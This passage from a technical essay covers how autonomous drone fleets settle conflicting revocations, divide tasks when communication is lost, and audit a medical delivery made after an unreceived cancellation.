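An outage can also leave two parties claiming authority over the same vehicles. A main control room and its backup might lose contact, each suspect that an attacker has taken over the other, and revoke each other's authority. Dougal examines the same conflict between two administrators of a messaging group. Accepting both revocations leaves nobody in charge, while rejecting both could leave an attacker in place. If the software picks a winner by timestamp or lowest hash, a dishonest administrator can adjust their message until it wins.

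Another option is to let the senior administrator win. Dougal objects that a junior could then never remove a senior, even with good reason. A senior who has just lost authority could also cancel that loss by sending a revocation that appears to predate it. The proposed solution is a neutral arbiter that periodically publishes a list of the events it has received. Any event missing from the list counts as later, which prevents backdating. Both administrators have to trust the arbiter, and software may have to reverse provisional decisions once the arbiter reports.

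A fixed order of priority is safer for a drone operator than for a messaging group, because a company or an army already has a chain of command and wants the senior person's orders to prevail, while members of a messaging group may be equals. The remaining danger is that someone steals a senior key. A person outside both control rooms should then decide which orders to follow, because the competing messages can't show which room the thief is in.

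Until someone decides, the vehicle could follow only the permissions that both sides allow. *GUARDTs* (2026) describes an earlier access-control scheme that combines conflicting policies in this way. However, if one control room permits landing only at the north field and the other only at the south, the vehicle may land at neither. It therefore still needs a fallback that neither side can remove, such as the medical drone's descent on the spot.

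Computer scientists who work on shared documents have a stricter rule. *Towards System-Oriented Formal Verification of Local-First Access Control* (2026) argues that a revocation must cancel concurrent acts as well as later ones, because otherwise a person who has lost access could backdate changes. Nobody can undo a delivery or an attack the way software can remove a paragraph from a document, so for physical acts, much of the protection against misuse of revoked access has to come from short expiry times and independent records.

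### Fleets that split and rejoin

Recent experiments mostly measure how well separated vehicles divide tasks among themselves. Liu and Zhang simulated drones carrying food and medicine across an area 10 km square, with radios that reached only 250 metres. The table shows results for 10 drones and 30 tasks with tight deadlines, averaged over 30 runs.

| Method | Tasks completed on time | Distance wasted |
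|---|---|---|
| Assignments fixed at the start by a standard method | 60% | None, by definition |
| The same method, renegotiating at each contact | 73% | 48 km |
| A fixed territory for each drone | 72% | 77 km |
| Liu and Zhang's method | 79% | 45 km |
| The standard method with full communication | 84% | None, by definition |

Most of the improvement came from letting drones change their plans during the mission. Fixed territories did about as well as renegotiation by the standard method. This is encouraging for operators who want to assign areas in signed envelopes. Liu and Zhang's drones still wasted over 40% of their total flight distance, mainly because reassignment made some trips pointless.

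One of their rules prevents reassignment when a drone is serving a task or is within 50 metres of it. Adding this rule cut the number of messages per completed task from 101 to 52, because drones stopped competing for tasks that were nearly finished. The medical drone could use the same rule for reassignment, but it should still obey a revocation. For example, if a cancellation arrives when the drone is 40 metres from the pad, it should land and keep the box locked.

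*Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication* (Lott and Honary, 2026) tested six methods of sharing tasks among simulated drones under 25 communication conditions. Every drone had the full task list, a synchronised clock and unlimited battery life, and the simulated obstacles and lost messages resemble accidental interference more than a deliberate attack. With ten targets to share out before the mission, two methods remained usable and stable throughout, while three became unstable or unusable as communication worsened. An operator should therefore test the chosen method at the message losses expected on the route.

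Brief disagreements may resolve themselves. *Decentralised Drone Swarm Formation under Silent Failures* (2026) allows two drones to claim the same place temporarily and settles the conflict at their next two-way exchange. If each message has a probability q of being lost, the chance of at least one such exchange in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − (1 − q)²)ⁿ

If half of all messages are lost, the chance is 25% on one attempt and 94% within ten. The formula assumes that messages are lost independently of each other. If a jammer blocks every message, q is 1 and the conflict lasts as long as the jamming.

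Some robot teams plan when their members will meet. In *MoRoCo* (2025), a robot leaving a team first helps its neighbours arrange a schedule without it. To rejoin, it returns to the operator and waits for another member. *Air-Ground Collaboration for Language-Specified Missions in Unknown Environments* (2025) uses an aircraft to carry data between ground robots that can't reach each other, and its communication system has worked in real-world experiments. An operator could similarly use a second drone to collect the log of one that has landed in a jammed area and deliver any revocations.

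Separated groups may also need a local leader. *Intelligent Three Level Learning Architecture for Autonomous UAV Swarms* (2026) has each cut-off group elect one, and *Bio-inspired Integrated Networking and Control for Large-Scale Swarm* (2025) requires one of two leaders to step down when their groups merge. Being elected should not give a leader the power to extend any group member's envelope, since, as *Federated Single-Agent Robotics* states, a failure doesn't create new authority.

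These designs deal much more with sharing tasks than with deciding which past acts were authorised. *The Three Dimensions of ROS 2 Middleware* (2026), a survey of widely used robot communication software, still lists reconciling states that diverge during an outage as an open problem.

### A delivery after cancellation

The following timeline returns to the medical drone and the van. Jamming cuts the command link but leaves GNSS working.

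| Time | Drone | Command |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Takes off under authority version 7 | Monitors the flight |
| 10:11 | Receives its last valid message | Loses contact |
| 10:15 | Passes km 18 | Cancels the delivery under version 8 and sends a van |
| 10:25 | Lands at the hospital, where a nurse signs for the box | Still lists the delivery as cancelled |
| 10:29 | Authenticates the station and obtains a signed time | Sends version 8 before anything else |
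| 10:30 | Acknowledges version 8, reports the delivery and starts uploading its log | Recalls the van |
| 10:33 | Finishes the upload and stays on the pad | Compares the records |

The drone acted within its authority. Its permission to deliver lasted until 10:35, it had been out of contact for 14 of the permitted 20 minutes, and the hospital was a listed site with a clear pad. The flight manager was entitled to cancel, but the cancellation couldn't bind the drone until the drone received it. By signing a 20-minute limit, the manager had accepted that the drone might act on an outdated order for that long. To prevent later disputes, the envelope should state that a cancellation takes effect when the drone receives it, not when the manager signs it.

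The delivery would have been unauthorised if a headwind had delayed the landing until 10:32, because the limit on time without contact ran out at 10:31. It would also have been unauthorised if the drone had received the cancellation at 10:24 and released the box anyway.

Under Zhao's method, the record must contain the evidence needed to check whether the drone delivered the box under version 7, within its limits and before it received a withdrawal. The issuer's system should supply the signed envelope and cancellation, with the time of each. The drone should supply its rule decisions at landing, its clock readings and every command message it received. The hospital should supply the nurse's receipt and the pad camera's recording, because the drone can't alter either.

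Proving that the cancellation didn't arrive earlier is the hardest part. Command's lack of an acknowledgement isn't enough, since jamming might have blocked only the reply. The secure element could sign a numbered receipt for every command message it verifies, so that nobody could delete one unnoticed. But altered software could have kept the message from reaching the secure element. Checking the software after landing would make that explanation less likely, and a recording from a separate radio receiver near the pad might show whether the message could be received there. If the drone's log has a gap between 10:15 and 10:25 and no other record covers it, Zhao's method classes the claim as "undecidable" rather than "supported" or "contradicted", and the investigator has to name the missing record.
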